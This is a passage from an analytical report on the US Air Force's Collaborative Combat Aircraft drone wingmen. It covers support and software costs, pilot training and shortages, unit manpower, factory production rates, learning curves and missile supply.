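
The Air Force expects s to be low because it plans to leave most CCAs parked in peacetime, when operators can practise in simulators. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF begins ground testing for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, selects Beale AFB*, a readiness unit at Beale in California will keep its aircraft fit to fly but fly them "minimally", and will need substantially fewer airmen than other weapon systems do. Fewer flights mean less fuel, fewer worn parts and fewer engine overhauls.

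This is the strongest reason to think CCAs will be cheaper to support than the usual split suggests. But the Air Force hasn't said how many airmen or how much money the plan would save. Some costs also don't depend on flying, since stored aircraft still need inspections, secure buildings and people who know how to get them ready.

A unit that rarely flies can manage with few mechanics, but it will need many more at short notice if the Air Force wants each aircraft to fly day after day in a war. Part-time units might supply some of them. Losey (2025), in *US Air Force drone wingmen to get own squadrons, chief nominee says*, reports that General Kenneth Wilsbach, then the nominee for chief of staff, said the Air National Guard and Air Force Reserve could be considered for CCA squadrons of their own. Separate squadrons may also raise personnel costs. Sharp had asked whether CCAs would share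 mechanics and support staff with crewed aircraft, and whether the Air Force would have to grow if they did not. If CCAs have their own squadrons and replace no crewed aircraft, most of their staff will add to the payroll.

It's also unclear how the aircraft would get to a war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won't Be 'Schoolhouse' to Teach Pilots*, reporters asked whether they would fly to forward bases or be shipped in crates. An Air Force spokesperson replied that the service was still working out how to use the aircraft and would probably not release the details. Shipping them would save flying hours, but they would take up space on transport aircraft and have to be reassembled on arrival.

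Pilots have to trust a CCA before they will rely on it in combat, and Kendall thinks building this trust will take exercises as well as simulations (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Exercises with real aircraft add back some of the flying hours the Air Force hopes to save.

### Software, datalinks and spare parts

Sharp expects unexpected costs from developing the software, keeping it up to date, and what he calls the "logistics tail", the chain of supplies and people behind each aircraft. He thinks these costs could exceed early estimates even if the programme's managers make no mistakes, because nobody understands them yet.

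A CCA relies much more on its software than a crewed fighter does, because a pilot can adapt to a new enemy tactic before the next update arrives. When an enemy changes its radars, missiles or jamming, engineers may have to change the CCA's mission autonomy software, test it in simulation and in flight, and install it across the fleet. The datalinks need updates too, because an enemy will look for ways to jam or break into them.

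Most of this work costs the same for 100 aircraft as for 1,000. Suppose, for illustration, that software upkeep cost $500 million a year, or $5 billion over ten years. The annual cost per aircraft would be $500,000 in a fleet of 1,000 and $3.3 million in a fleet of 150. The ease of copying software, which advocates count as one of its great advantages, lowers the cost per aircraft only if the Air Force buys many aircraft.

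The Air Force also wants to use the autonomy in other programmes, so its accountants will have to decide how much of the cost belongs to CCA. Sharp found no clear answer. Charging a large share to other budgets would make CCAs look cheaper without saving taxpayers any money.

Buying the software separately from the aircraft adds to the testing. The Air Force chose two suppliers of mission autonomy software, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, according to Harper's *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones* (2026). If each program must run on both aircraft, engineers have four combinations to check after a major change. Competition between the suppliers may lower the price of the software enough to cover the cost of the extra testing, which will continue for as long as both programs remain in service.

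If the Air Force flies two aircraft designs, it also needs two sets of spare parts, manuals and repair training. In return, a fault in one design need not ground the whole fleet. The extra cost is easiest to bear when each design has a long production run, and hardest at a small base that has to stock parts for both.

### The Lightning Bug

The AQM-34 Lightning Bug, a cheap jet drone built by Ryan Aeronautical, photographed enemy territory during the Vietnam War. Its support costs surprised the American military. The Air Force cited it as an instructive example in 2015, when it asked companies for low-cost drone designs, and Sharp uses it as his main historical comparison.

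The Lightning Bug originally landed by parachute, which damaged too many airframes. Ryan and the Air Force switched to midair retrieval, in which a CH-3 helicopter caught the drone with a hook once it was back in safe airspace. The retrieval rate was 96.7 percent, but the system needed helicopters, special equipment and trained crews, and a 1972 survey attributed half of the Lightning Bug's total operating cost to it. Crewed aircraft also escorted the drone and supported its missions, which added work for their pilots.

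Moving the drones was expensive too. By one estimate, 36 Lightning Bugs took up nearly as much airlift as 72 F-4s, the standard American fighter of the time. Navigation errors also made the Lightning Bug miss its planned targets more than half the time, so each useful set of photographs cost at least twice as much as a single flight.

The Lightning Bug was still a useful aircraft, and some of its 25 or more variants arrived on budget and on schedule, but many did not. Sharp blames this partly on enthusiasts' unrealistic expectations and sees the same risk in the excitement about CCA.

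The first CCAs avoid the worst of these costs by using runways for takeoff and landing, and Sharp thinks experience with the Lightning Bug helps explain why the Air Force prefers this. The costs could return with Increment 2, for which the Air Force is considering aircraft that don't need a runway. A parachute or launching rail might add little to an aircraft's price but raise support costs by requiring more vehicles, crews and transport flights. Relying on crewed jets to find targets can also add to a CCA's cost, as needing escorts did for earlier drones. Those jets would often be flying anyway, but if they fly extra missions to direct CCAs, part of their cost should be counted as the CCA's.

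### No official estimate yet

By October 2026 the Air Force had signed production contracts for two designs but still had no complete plan for supporting them. "Honestly, we're just starting to develop the sustainment framework for the CCAs," said Lieutenant General Linda Hurry that month, according to Harper. Hurry heads Air Force Materiel Command, which is responsible for maintenance and supply. She called it good news that the work was starting so early, and said her staff were talking to the manufacturers about parts suppliers. The work is starting years before the planned fleet of 500 in 2032, but after the Air Force chose the aircraft, and that choice settles much of what they will cost to maintain.

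The Air Force has published no estimate of CCA support costs that could replace Sharp's, and neither have outside auditors. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, has individual assessments of 12 Air Force programmes, but none of CCA.

The Air Force's sustainment centre, which will look after CCAs, is already short of people and parts. Hurry said that it had about 2,600 unfilled posts and that the service faced a $14 billion "hole" in spare parts. Sharp's cheapest scenario puts the total cost of supporting 1,000 CCAs for ten years at the same amount. Hurry hopes that software which predicts failures will help mechanics use their time better. If the shortages last, the Air Force could keep CCA spending low by not buying parts, but then some of the aircraft would not be ready to fly.

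### Affordable by comparison

Sharp's comparison with the F-35 makes CCAs look cheaper than they are, because the F-35 fleet is much larger and will last much longer. If $125 billion is 9 percent of the F-35's total, that total is about $1.4 trillion, or roughly $560 million for each of 2,500 aircraft. A CCA in the most expensive scenario costs $125 million, or 22 percent as much, but serves for only ten years. If an F-35 serves for 30 years, about the average age of the Air Force's fighters today, it costs nearly $19 million a year, against $12.5 million for the CCA. In the cheapest scenario, the CCA costs $3.5 million a year, less than a fifth of the F-35's cost.

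The short life is deliberate. Losey (2024) reported in *No 30-year-old drone wingmen* that the Air Force does not want to be flying 30-year-old CCAs. Newer designs could use better software and sensors, and the service would spend less on maintaining old airframes. But an air force that wants to keep 1,000 CCAs in service for 30 years has to buy the fleet three times.

CCAs also have to fit into a budget that is already too small for the Air Force's other plans. Sharp assumed the Air Force would have $14.3 billion a year for new aircraft. The bombers, fighters, tankers, trainers and radar aircraft he expected it to buy between fiscal 2028 and 2038 would cost an average of about $20 billion a year at the prices he used. A thousand CCAs would add between $0.8 billion and $3.4 billion a year, before any support costs. Sharp thinks the Air Force and Congress might sacrifice CCAs to save crewed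 aircraft.

He nevertheless considers the fleet "pretty affordable" compared with the Air Force's other programmes. Even at the high end, it would take less than 5 percent of the service's total spending over ten years if budgets follow current trends, and it would cost less over its life than many crewed aircraft programmes. He worries that Congress has heard mostly about the price of one airframe. He warns that if members later receive a bill several times larger than they expected, they may conclude that the Air Force misled them, and may cut or cancel a programme that was worth its full cost.

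## What pilots cost and what they contribute

An air force with crewed fighters spends years training pilots and then has to keep them flying, because pilots, unlike the software in a parked CCA, get out of practice.

### How the Air Force makes a fighter pilot

American student pilots start on a basic trainer. Those bound for fighters or bombers then move to the supersonic T-38C, while future tanker and transport pilots move to a different aircraft, according to *Replacing Aging Trainer Aircraft is a Question More of Cost* from RAND, a research organisation that does many of the Air Force's studies. The U.S. Air Force's *Final EIS for T-7A Recapitalization at Sheppard AFB, Texas* (2026) covers the replacement of the old T-38C by the new T-7A at one base. After the T-38C, fighter pilots take a course on the fighter they will fly and then join a squadron, where they fly as wingmen before qualifying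 to lead other aircraft and later to instruct.

In 2018 GAO reported Air Force officials' estimate that it took about five years and $3 million to $11 million to develop a fighter pilot who could lead combat missions. RAND broke down the cost of training by aircraft type in 2019, and Sandboxx News' *How much does it cost to train an Air Force pilot?* (2023) adjusted its figures for inflation:

| Aircraft | 2018 dollars | 2023 dollars |
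|---|---|---|
| C-17 transport | $1.1 million | $1.3 million |
| F-16 | $5.6 million | $6.8 million |
| F-15C | $9.2 million | $11.1 million |
| F-35A | $10.2 million | $12.3 million |
| F-22 | $10.9 million | $13.2 million |

The adjustment accounts only for general inflation, not for any changes in the courses or in the cost of flying the jets. On these figures, training an F-35 pilot costs about an eighth as much as buying an F-35.

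Pilots then have to keep flying. The National Guard Bureau (2020) expected 18 F-35As at a Wisconsin base to make up to 6,222 airfield operations a year. A takeoff and a landing count as two operations, so that is at most about 3,100 sorties, or 173 per aircraft. Fighter squadrons typically have 1.25 pilots per aircraft, because some pilots have to plan, supervise or rest while others fly (Heather Penney, *Want Combat Airpower?*, Mitchell Institute, 2025). Each pilot would therefore fly up to 138 sorties a year, or about 200 hours if each lasts an hour and a half. The real number is lower, because practice landings also count as operations.

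An F-35 costs more than $6 million a year to operate and support, or about $5 million per pilot at 1.25 pilots per aircraft. Within three years, a pilot's flying has cost more than the $12.3 million spent on their original training.

### The shortage and the bottleneck

The Air Force can't fill the fighter pilot posts it already has. FLYING's *Air Force Pilot Shortage Could Send Some to Noncombat Roles* cites a service memo that put the shortage at 1,848 pilots, including 1,142 fighter pilots, figures that Penney dates to 2024. The fighter pilot shortage grew from nearly 200 in 2006 to more than 1,000 by 2017. It was still about 1,000 in July 2026, despite a $50,000 retention bonus, according to Simple Flying's *Why The US Air Force Is Short 1,000 Fighter Pilots* (2026). Penney reports that more than half of the fighter pilots who are free to leave in any year do so.

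Training more students in flight school would help only up to a point, because graduates still need years in a squadron to become experienced pilots. The Air Force told the Senate Armed Services Committee that it wants to train 1,500 pilots of all kinds a year. *Hurry Up and Wait* (2023), a dissertation from RAND's graduate school, measures a squadron's "absorption capacity", the number of inexperienced pilots it can turn into experienced ones each year. This capacity depends on having enough aircraft and experienced pilots to teach the new ones, and the Air Force has been losing both.

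If the Air Force lost 100 experienced F-35 pilots in a war, training their replacements would cost about $1.2 billion and take around five years. Replacing 100 CCAs at $30 million each would cost more, at $3 billion, but take much less time. To have 500 CCAs by 2032, the Air Force needs roughly 80 or 90 a year from its two suppliers, and at that rate 100 aircraft would take a little over a year. *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Anduril's Ohio factory completed its first YFQ-44A on 27 July 2026.

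The comparison is somewhat unfair to pilots. The Air Force always has students partway through training, so the first replacements would arrive quickly, but without the experience of the pilots they replaced. The figure for CCAs also assumes a production line already running at the planned rate.

Penney uses the Second World War to show what happens when an air force can't replace its experienced pilots. Germany lost an average of 65 percent of its fighter strength every six months between May 1940 and December 1942. It shortened training to replace pilots faster, and by 1943 its new pilots had about half the flying hours of Allied trainees. In the first half of 1944 it lost 250 percent of its fighter strength. Japan began the war with pilots who had trained for more than three years, on a course that failed 70 percent of candidates. By 1944 its replacement pilots trained for two to six months.

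The United States did much better. Its army air corps graduated only 184 pilots from advanced training in 1937, but the wartime force had produced more than 250,000 by the end of the war. Each still received about 140 hours of flight instruction. A country can train pilots in large numbers if it has enough instructors, aircraft and fuel. But trainees in 1943 didn't have to master sensors and weapons nearly as complex as those of an F-35, and today's Air Force has few spare fighters for training.

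### What experience adds

Penney objects to treating pilots as merely a cost. They can make sense of ambiguous information, apply an idea from an unrelated situation and keep going when they lose contact with their commanders. She thinks software is weakest in these cases. Experienced pilots also lead formations, and the wingmen who fly with them learn from their judgement.

Her evidence that experience matters goes back to the First World War. One British pilot recalled that most replacements reached his unit with 15 to 20 hours in the air. By the end of the war, Allied replacements survived an average of three weeks after they began flying in combat.

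Veterans did better than novices partly because the weakest pilots tended to die before becoming veterans. More importantly, these cases involve only well-trained and badly trained people, so they can't show how people compare with software.

Penney relies on software engineers at the leading CCA companies, who she reports unanimously considered AI that could replace a pilot to be decades away. That was in January 2025, and AI has improved so quickly since then that the forecast is now a poor guide. Even before that forecast, software had beaten an experienced fighter pilot in simulated dogfights. Her underlying worry about how software would handle surprises in war is harder to dismiss, because an air force can't stage a real war to find out.

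Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which the Air Force set up to work out how to use CCAs. He said at a February panel, published as the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), that his unit treats mission autonomy much like a student pilot. The software first has to stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft, and then the unit gives it harder tasks. The goal is software as good as a highly proficient fighter pilot.

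If that works, software would avoid the spiral that ruined the German and Japanese air forces, because shooting down a CCA leaves every other copy of its program intact.

For now, the objection is much stronger against replacing crewed fighters than against adding CCAs to them, because a pilot would still make the difficult judgements. A shortage of experienced pilots is even a reason to buy CCAs, since each good pilot could then command more firepower.

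### A new job for the pilot

*US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave high-level instructions to an FQ-44 in flight. Pilots have to learn this skill in addition to flying the F-22. Jensen had said in February that the mental burden of managing other aircraft in the formation was "quite high", though he expected it to fall as the software improved.

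There is some evidence for that. Helfrich, the Air Force's fighter buyer, told the same panel that pilots testing the control display at first wanted to see all the information and control every small action. After watching the software perform a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave it broader orders, like a coach calling plays. Jensen wants the tablet to be as easy to use as a smartphone, with no manual or training course.

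An easy-to-use tablet would solve only part of the problem. The pilot also has to know how the aircraft will respond to an order, and that can change. On one test flight in February, Anduril's aircraft switched from Shield AI's mission software to a second program without landing. Jensen hopes that companies will eventually fix a fault overnight and load the new version the next morning, but pilots could then have a wingman that behaves differently from the day before. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, admitted that the service doesn't yet know how to prepare crews for such changes.

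Other crews need some preparation too. Jensen gave the example of a strike by 150 aircraft, in which everyone has to trust the CCAs to stay at their assigned altitudes, including on the way home. Much of this learning can happen in simulators, so it probably won't add much to the cost of training a pilot, but adding CCAs to a crewed force won't reduce that cost.

### Who works in a unit without pilots

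The U.S. Air Force's *Draft Environmental Assessment* (2026) contains the clearest manpower plan for CCAs. The service prepared it before basing its first two CCA units at Creech in Nevada.

| Unit | Aircraft (maximum) | People | People per aircraft | Sorties per aircraft per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental Operations Unit | 12 | 155 | 13 | 43 |
| Test and Training Unit One | 40 | 399 | 10 | 33 |

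Contractors would fill 131 of the 155 posts in the experimental unit. The test and training unit would be almost entirely military, with 332 enlisted airmen, 47 officers and 20 civilians. Forty crewed fighters would need 50 pilots at the usual ratio, so the test and training unit would have nearly as many officers as a crewed unit would have pilots. However, the plan doesn't specify how many of those officers would direct aircraft, and a crewed unit also has officers who aren't pilots.

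These numbers look high compared with the Air Force's description of the readiness unit planned for Beale. A spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that CCAs needed "an order of magnitude" fewer people than traditional fighter or remotely piloted units. If a fighter unit had 20 people per aircraft, that would mean two per CCA, compared with ten in the training unit at Creech. But Creech would test aircraft, train operators and fly about seven sorties each working day, while Beale would mostly keep its aircraft ready. Two people per aircraft may be enough for storage, but there is no evidence yet that so few could keep a squadron flying through a war.

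The best evidence for a small crew comes from a week of flights at Edwards, in California, in April 2026. *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that members of Jensen's unit ran every sortie without engineers or test pilots at the controls. They used a rugged laptop to load missions, start the taxi and takeoff, and send new orders in flight. Anduril said "a handful" of maintainers with a few days' training had been enough. But Anduril sells the aircraft, its own technicians also worked on the jet, and the jet went back to the company's site afterwards. A few days of training may be enough to refuel and inspect a CCA, but not to find an intermittent fault in a datalink at a distant base.

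In July the unit practised operating from Creech, and Air Force Materiel Command said that working across different locations was itself a significant learning objective. The Air Force has started to call its future CCA units "autonomous fighter squadrons", but in February Jensen could not say who would serve in them. His unit was still working out whether people in existing specialties could do the jobs or the Air Force had to create a new specialty.

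Software staff take over some of the work that pilots used to do. After a training flight, pilots ask each other why they made each decision until they find the cause of a mistake. In early demonstrations of mission autonomy, engineers searched the code for answers, but Jensen's team soon decided that this would never work in a pilots' debrief. The unit is now working with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and others on a better method, and Jensen would like to ask a large language model what the aircraft did and why. The model's explanation could be fluent but wrong, so someone would have to check it against the recorded data.

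The Air Force is short of engineers as well as pilots. Harper reports that Air Force Materiel Command has about 8,200 unfilled posts, including posts for maintainers, engineers and contracting staff. Collaborative combat aircraft could ease the shortage of pilots while worsening the shortage of engineers. That may still be a good trade because civilian companies also train engineers, although the Air Force has to compete with those companies to hire them.

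### Practising with real aircraft

Pilots need some practice with real CCAs. The Air Force required the base for its first CCA units to be close to F-22s and F-35s so that the crewed and uncrewed aircraft could train together. In September, Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that CCAs would join Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed aircraft. Maintainers need live flights too, since they can't fully learn to prepare a jet for its next sortie if it never flies.

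This flying reduces the saving from storage, though probably only slightly. The two Creech units together plan 1,820 sorties a year for 52 aircraft, or 35 per aircraft. That is about a fifth of the maximum for each F-35 in Wisconsin, and the Creech units will do the testing and training.

The notional plan has 1,000 CCAs and 500 crewed fighters, with 625 pilots. If each pilot flew ten sorties a year with two CCAs, each CCA would fly 12 or 13 times a year. At 50 such sorties per pilot, each CCA would fly about 63 times, still little more than a third of the F-35 maximum. Most of the saving would disappear only if pilots took CCAs on nearly every training flight.

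Pilots might want to practise with real CCAs at first. Helfrich said the software had behaved in flight as it did in simulation, though the team was still learning how to account for wind. If that continues, pilots can do more of their practice with simulated CCAs. Penney warns that simulators can't replace live flying for building a pilot's own judgement, but pilots can do that flying in crewed jets without real CCAs beside them.

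### How many pilots an air force would still need

If CCAs only support crewed fighters, the 500 fighters in the notional plan still need 625 pilots. The savings come from expanding the fleet without training more pilots. Adding 1,000 crewed fighters instead of 1,000 CCAs would require another 1,250 pilots, more than the current shortage, and about $15 billion to train them. These figures are upper limits on the savings, because a CCA does less than a crewed fighter. If three CCAs did the work of one crewed jet, the Air Force would avoid training about 420 pilots and save $5 billion. This is small compared with Sharp's estimate of $35 billion to $125 billion for the CCA fleet, but the Air Force would struggle to find 420 more pilots even if it had the money to train them.

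Gunzinger and Penney (2026), in *Rebuilding American Airpower*, concluded from a wargame over Taiwan that uncrewed aircraft add to crewed ones without replacing them. They want at least 300 F-47s, which would need about 375 pilots. However, their wargame compared two forces that each mixed crewed and uncrewed aircraft, so it didn't test whether uncrewed fighters could replace crewed ones entirely.

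Replacing all 500 crewed fighters would save far more. The Air Force would no longer spend about $7.7 billion training each generation of 625 pilots, and it could stop most of the flying that keeps them proficient. Operating 500 fighters costs about $3 billion a year at F-35 rates, though part of that would still go to supporting the uncrewed replacements. Under Musk's proposal for remotely controlled fighters, the Air Force would still need people to fly them, but they could do much of their training in simulators.

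The larger saving depends on software that can fight without a pilot's judgement, and so far pilots are helping to develop it. Jensen's unit works with instructors from the Air Force's weapons school, who are some of the service's best tacticians, on how pilots and CCAs should fly together. An air force that stopped training fighter pilots would eventually run out of people with that experience, and would need another way to judge whether its software fought well.

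## How many aircraft factories can build

How soon an air force can replace a lost autonomous aircraft depends on factories and their suppliers, since the software can be copied in minutes. By late 2026 the two makers of the CCA had said they could together build more than 200 a year, but the Air Force planned to buy far fewer for the rest of the decade.

### What slows an aircraft factory

A fighter factory mostly assembles parts that other companies make, so it can't build aircraft faster than the scarcest part arrives. Engines are often scarce, because few companies can make turbine blades that survive extreme heat. Large castings (molten metal poured into a mould) and forgings (hot metal shaped under a heavy press) cause similar delays, because few firms make them to aircraft standards and those firms can't add capacity quickly. Stealth coatings have to be applied slowly and precisely,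 because small flaws can show up on radar.

Anduril designed the Fury to need as few of these parts as possible. Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026) reports that the company chose aluminium over titanium, which is harder to machine, and tried to avoid castings and forgings. Anduril says that 94 percent of the components are commercially available, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). The engine comes from a production line that already supplies business jets. Using aluminium sacrifices some performance, because titanium withstands more heat and carries more load for its size.

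General Atomics uses a common core, a basic aircraft that it can adapt for different missions. Its CCA shares about 80 percent of its design with the XQ-67A, an earlier test jet, and the core can take any of 13 commercial engines, FlightGlobal reported in 2025. A shortage of one engine therefore need not stop production for long, although the company would have to retest the aircraft with another. General Atomics has also built a facility to apply stealth coatings faster.

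Electronics and software are harder to simplify. In 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s for a year because a computer upgrade called TR-3 wasn't ready. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, kept building the jets and put just over 100 into storage, according to people who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine for *F-35 Deliveries Soared to New Record in 2025*. Deliveries resumed, but in January 2026 the upgraded jets were still limited to training, according to Breaking Defense.

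CCAs could run into the same trouble, because they depend on mission software that the Air Force buys from other companies. Flight software has already interrupted testing once. On 6 April 2026, an autopilot error involving weight and balance caused one of General Atomics' three prototypes to crash shortly after takeoff. Defence Industry Europe reported that the other two returned to testing after software corrections.

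### The line in Ohio

Anduril has spent about $1 billion on Arsenal-1, the factory near Columbus where it builds the Fury. The line has 22 workstations, each with about the same amount of work. Technicians assemble the structure at the first four, then install the hydraulics, fuel system and electronics, where most quality problems occur. They add the landing gear, wings and engine from station 12 onward, and the last three stations are for testing.

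With one shift a day, each aircraft moves to the next station every five days. If those are working days, a full line finishes about 50 aircraft a year, which matches Anduril's initial goal. The company says three shifts would cut the time at each station to a day and six hours and raise output to 150 aircraft a year. At that pace, a line running 250 days a year would finish 200 aircraft, so a figure of 150 leaves some room for stoppages.

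Anduril's assembly line has almost no robots. John Malone, who runs this part of production, used to work at Tesla and says that trying to automate everything nearly ruined the Model 3's launch. He would rather let technicians find the problems first. They have gone through three versions of the cart that carries the unfinished aircraft, and Anduril is dropping an adhesive that workers struggled to apply correctly. Hand assembly makes the line cheap to start and easy to change, but tripling output means finding and training many more people.

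About 30 workers, trained in California, started the production line in March 2026. At first they followed each aircraft through all 22 stations. As the workforce grows, each technician will learn only one or two stations, which shortens training. Anduril expected to have 250 people at the site by the end of the year and plans for 4,000 over the next decade, though many of them will make other weapons.

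The first Ohio-built aircraft, finished in July, took 126 days, as Ryan reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (2026). That is about 90 working days, against 110 at the planned single-shift pace. This is a good start, but one aircraft doesn't show that the factory will finish another every five days. That rate requires 22 aircraft on the line at once and suppliers who can keep all of them moving. Malone says there is room to set aside aircraft that are waiting for parts while output is low, but there will be much less once the line is full.

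### Claimed, ordered and delivered

General Atomics has given different figures for how many CCAs it can build. In March 2025 Dave Alexander, president of its aircraft division, told Defense One (2025) that the existing factory could "easily" reach 12 to 18 a month, though it would have to build up to that rate. In July 2026 the company said in *GA-ASI Highlights CCA Leadership at Farnborough* (2026) that it had converted its main production facility to make six a month. Both figures can be true, because the first is the factory's potential output and the second is what the company has set it up to make. Six a month, or 72 a year, is the better guide to the near future.

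In October, General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing company, to help design and build the FQ-42's fuselage (Singsit, 2026, *GA-ASI selects Spirit Defense for FQ-42 combat aircraft fuselage work*). The aim is to meet the Air Force's rising demand over the next six years (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up*). Spirit's workers and tools can relieve a shortage of either at General Atomics, but final assembly will then depend on Spirit's schedule.

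The Air Force has kept the size of its first orders secret, but in June it was aiming for more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*. Reports of deliveries are incomplete. General Atomics handed over a new FQ-42 at Creech in September, according to Singsit's *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* (2026). In March, Anduril declined to tell FlightGlobal how many Furies it had built, although at least two were flying.

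| Aircraft | Claimed capacity per year | Ordered or planned | Built or delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril FQ-44A | 50 at first, up to 150 with three shifts | Order size undisclosed | First Ohio-built aircraft in July 2026; total undisclosed |
| General Atomics FQ-42A | 72 | Order size undisclosed | Three prototypes, one of which crashed; at least one more aircraft by September 2026 |
| F-35 | 156 | Nearly 300 in the latest contract, for all customers | 110 delivered in 2024, 191 in 2025 |
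| F-47 | No rate published | At least 185 planned | Test aircraft in production; first flight due in 2028 |

Anduril and General Atomics say their CCA lines can together build 222 aircraft a year. Buying 150 between 2027 and 2029 would use only 50 a year of that capacity. If the Air Force bought no more than that by the end of 2029 but wanted 500 by the end of 2032, it would need another 350 in three years, or about 117 a year. Anduril working one shift and General Atomics building six a month could just meet that, with a combined 122 a year.

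Money looks like a tighter limit than factory space. At $30 million each, 117 aircraft a year would cost $3.5 billion, about three and a half times the Air Force's request for 2027. Without a firm order, a supplier has little reason to buy machines or hire people to raise output. Anduril built its factory before it had the orders to fill it. To reduce the risk, it set up the floor so that nearly everything can be moved, and it plans to make cruise missiles and other drones on the same site.

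### The F-35 and the F-47

For now, the expensive crewed fighter is also the one that factories build in large numbers. Lockheed delivered a record 191 F-35s in 2025, but some had been in storage. The Pentagon's contract managers told Bloomberg that only 98 of them were due that year and the other 93 were late (*Lockheed’s Record F-35 Jet Deliveries Last Year Come With Caveat*, 2026). Lockheed's stated production rate of 156 a year is a fairer comparison with the CCA plants. That output supplies three American services and many foreign customers. The F-35 first flew in 2006, but annual deliveries did not pass 100 until 2019.

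If Anduril reached 150 aircraft a year by 2030, within about five years of the Fury's first flight, that would be strong evidence that simple uncrewed fighters can be put into mass production faster than crewed ones. The Ohio plant might still produce less fighting power than Lockheed's, since an F-35 carries more and has far better sensors.

F-47 production will start later and probably be smaller. Boeing is building test aircraft, and its contract includes priced options for a first, slow stage of production, according to Military Times' *F-47 program producing test aircraft on schedule for 2028 flight* (2026). Aviation Week reported that an expansion of the St. Louis factory for full-rate production is due to be finished by 2030. At an illustrative rate of 24 aircraft a year, building the planned 185 would take almost eight years.

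### The learning curve

Aircraft get cheaper as a factory builds more of them. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described a regular pattern in which the cost of an aircraft falls by the same percentage each time total output doubles:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(log2 b)

C(n) is the cost of the nth aircraft, C(1) is the cost of the first, and b is the fraction of the cost that remains after each doubling of the number built. If b is 0.85, the second aircraft costs 85 percent as much as the first, the fourth about 72 percent, the 150th about 31 percent, and the 1,000th about 20 percent. Most of the saving therefore comes in the first 150 aircraft, and the next 850 lower the cost per aircraft by only another 11 percent of the first one's cost.

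The F-35 is now on the flat part of this curve. Lockheed Martin has delivered roughly 1,300, so at 156 a year, doubling that total will take more than eight years. Even with b at 0.85, learning would lower the cost by less than 2 percent a year, which ordinary inflation would hide. The company says the price rose by less than inflation in the latest contract, for nearly 300 jets. That is about what the curve predicts, although upgrades also affect the price.

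A new design starts again near the top of the learning curve, where each aircraft costs the most to build. The Air Force wants to buy CCAs in successive increments and doesn't want to keep any of them for decades, so it may replace a design just as it becomes cheap to build. General Atomics' common core partly solves this problem, because workers who have built one version already know how to build much of the next.

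### One maker or two

Dividing the work between two companies also slows learning. If each builds 75 of the first 150 aircraft, the last one from each line costs about 36 percent of the first, compared with 31 percent if one company builds them all. In total, the 150 aircraft cost about 17 percent more when the work is split. If a single company would have charged an average of $30 million per aircraft, the split adds about $760 million to the $4.5 billion total.

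The real penalty is probably smaller, because an engine that has been in production for years is already far down its own learning curve, as are many of the other commercial parts. If such parts make up half the price, the split adds about 8 percent. But the split also duplicates some costs that the curve leaves out, such as tools, testing and development.

In return, the Air Force gets a rival for each supplier. At a penalty of 17 percent, competition pays for itself if it makes both companies charge 14 percent less than a lone supplier would have, and at 8 percent, if it makes them charge about 7 or 8 percent less. These discounts are plausible, but the contract prices are secret. In the 1980s the Air Force divided its orders for fighter engines between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. It got better warranties and more reliable engines, but analysts still argue about whether it saved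 money.

A second manufacturer also limits the damage when the other has a problem. After the April crash, the Air Force could keep flying Anduril's aircraft while General Atomics corrected its software. In a war, a fire or a missing part at one factory would not stop all production. This benefit alone might justify spending a few hundred million dollars, provided that the two designs don't rely on the same supplier for a critical part.

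### Whether volume wins

Advocates of mass production often cite the Second World War. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 military aircraft and Germany about 40,000. Germany had built about 25,000 the year before, yet its air force collapsed despite the increase because it was running out of trained pilots and then of fuel. Higher production helped the United States because it could also supply the pilots, fuel and everything else its aircraft needed.

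Uncrewed fighters remove the shortage of pilots from that list, which is an argument in their favour, but the other limits remain and production still takes time. If both CCA makers ran at their full claimed capacity, they would deliver 18 or 19 aircraft a month. An air force that lost five a day would use up a month's production in four days. Going from one shift to three would take months of hiring and training, and suppliers would also need to speed up. In a short war, the number of aircraft in service on the first day would matter far more than factory capacity, though production could decide a war that lasted for years.

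### Missiles and engines

The first CCAs are mainly missile carriers, so their usefulness depends on the supply of missiles. A fleet of 500 carrying two AMRAAMs each (the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile) would need 1,000 missiles for one full load. RTX, the manufacturer, agreed with the Pentagon in February 2026 to raise output over several years from roughly 1,200 a year to at least 1,900. Even at the higher rate, one full load would take more than half a year's production. If a tenth of the CCAs fired both missiles each day, they would use up a year's production at that rate in 19 days. Crewed fighters and allied air forces also need the same missiles.

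An air force with more launchers than missiles could still use the extra aircraft as decoys, jammers or scouts. It might also waste fewer missiles, because an aircraft that fires from closer range gives the target less time to escape. But past a certain point, spending another $30 million on missiles would add more fighting power than buying one more CCA.

Manufacturers are trying to increase the supply of munitions. In *Delivering at Scale*, Lockheed Martin reports a 220 percent increase in deliveries of six critical munitions but doesn't say how many it delivered before the increase. DefenseScoop reports that the Air Force also intends to buy nearly 28,000 low-cost cruise missiles over five years. Those missiles attack ground targets and can't replace an AMRAAM in air combat, although they could destroy enemy fighters before takeoff.

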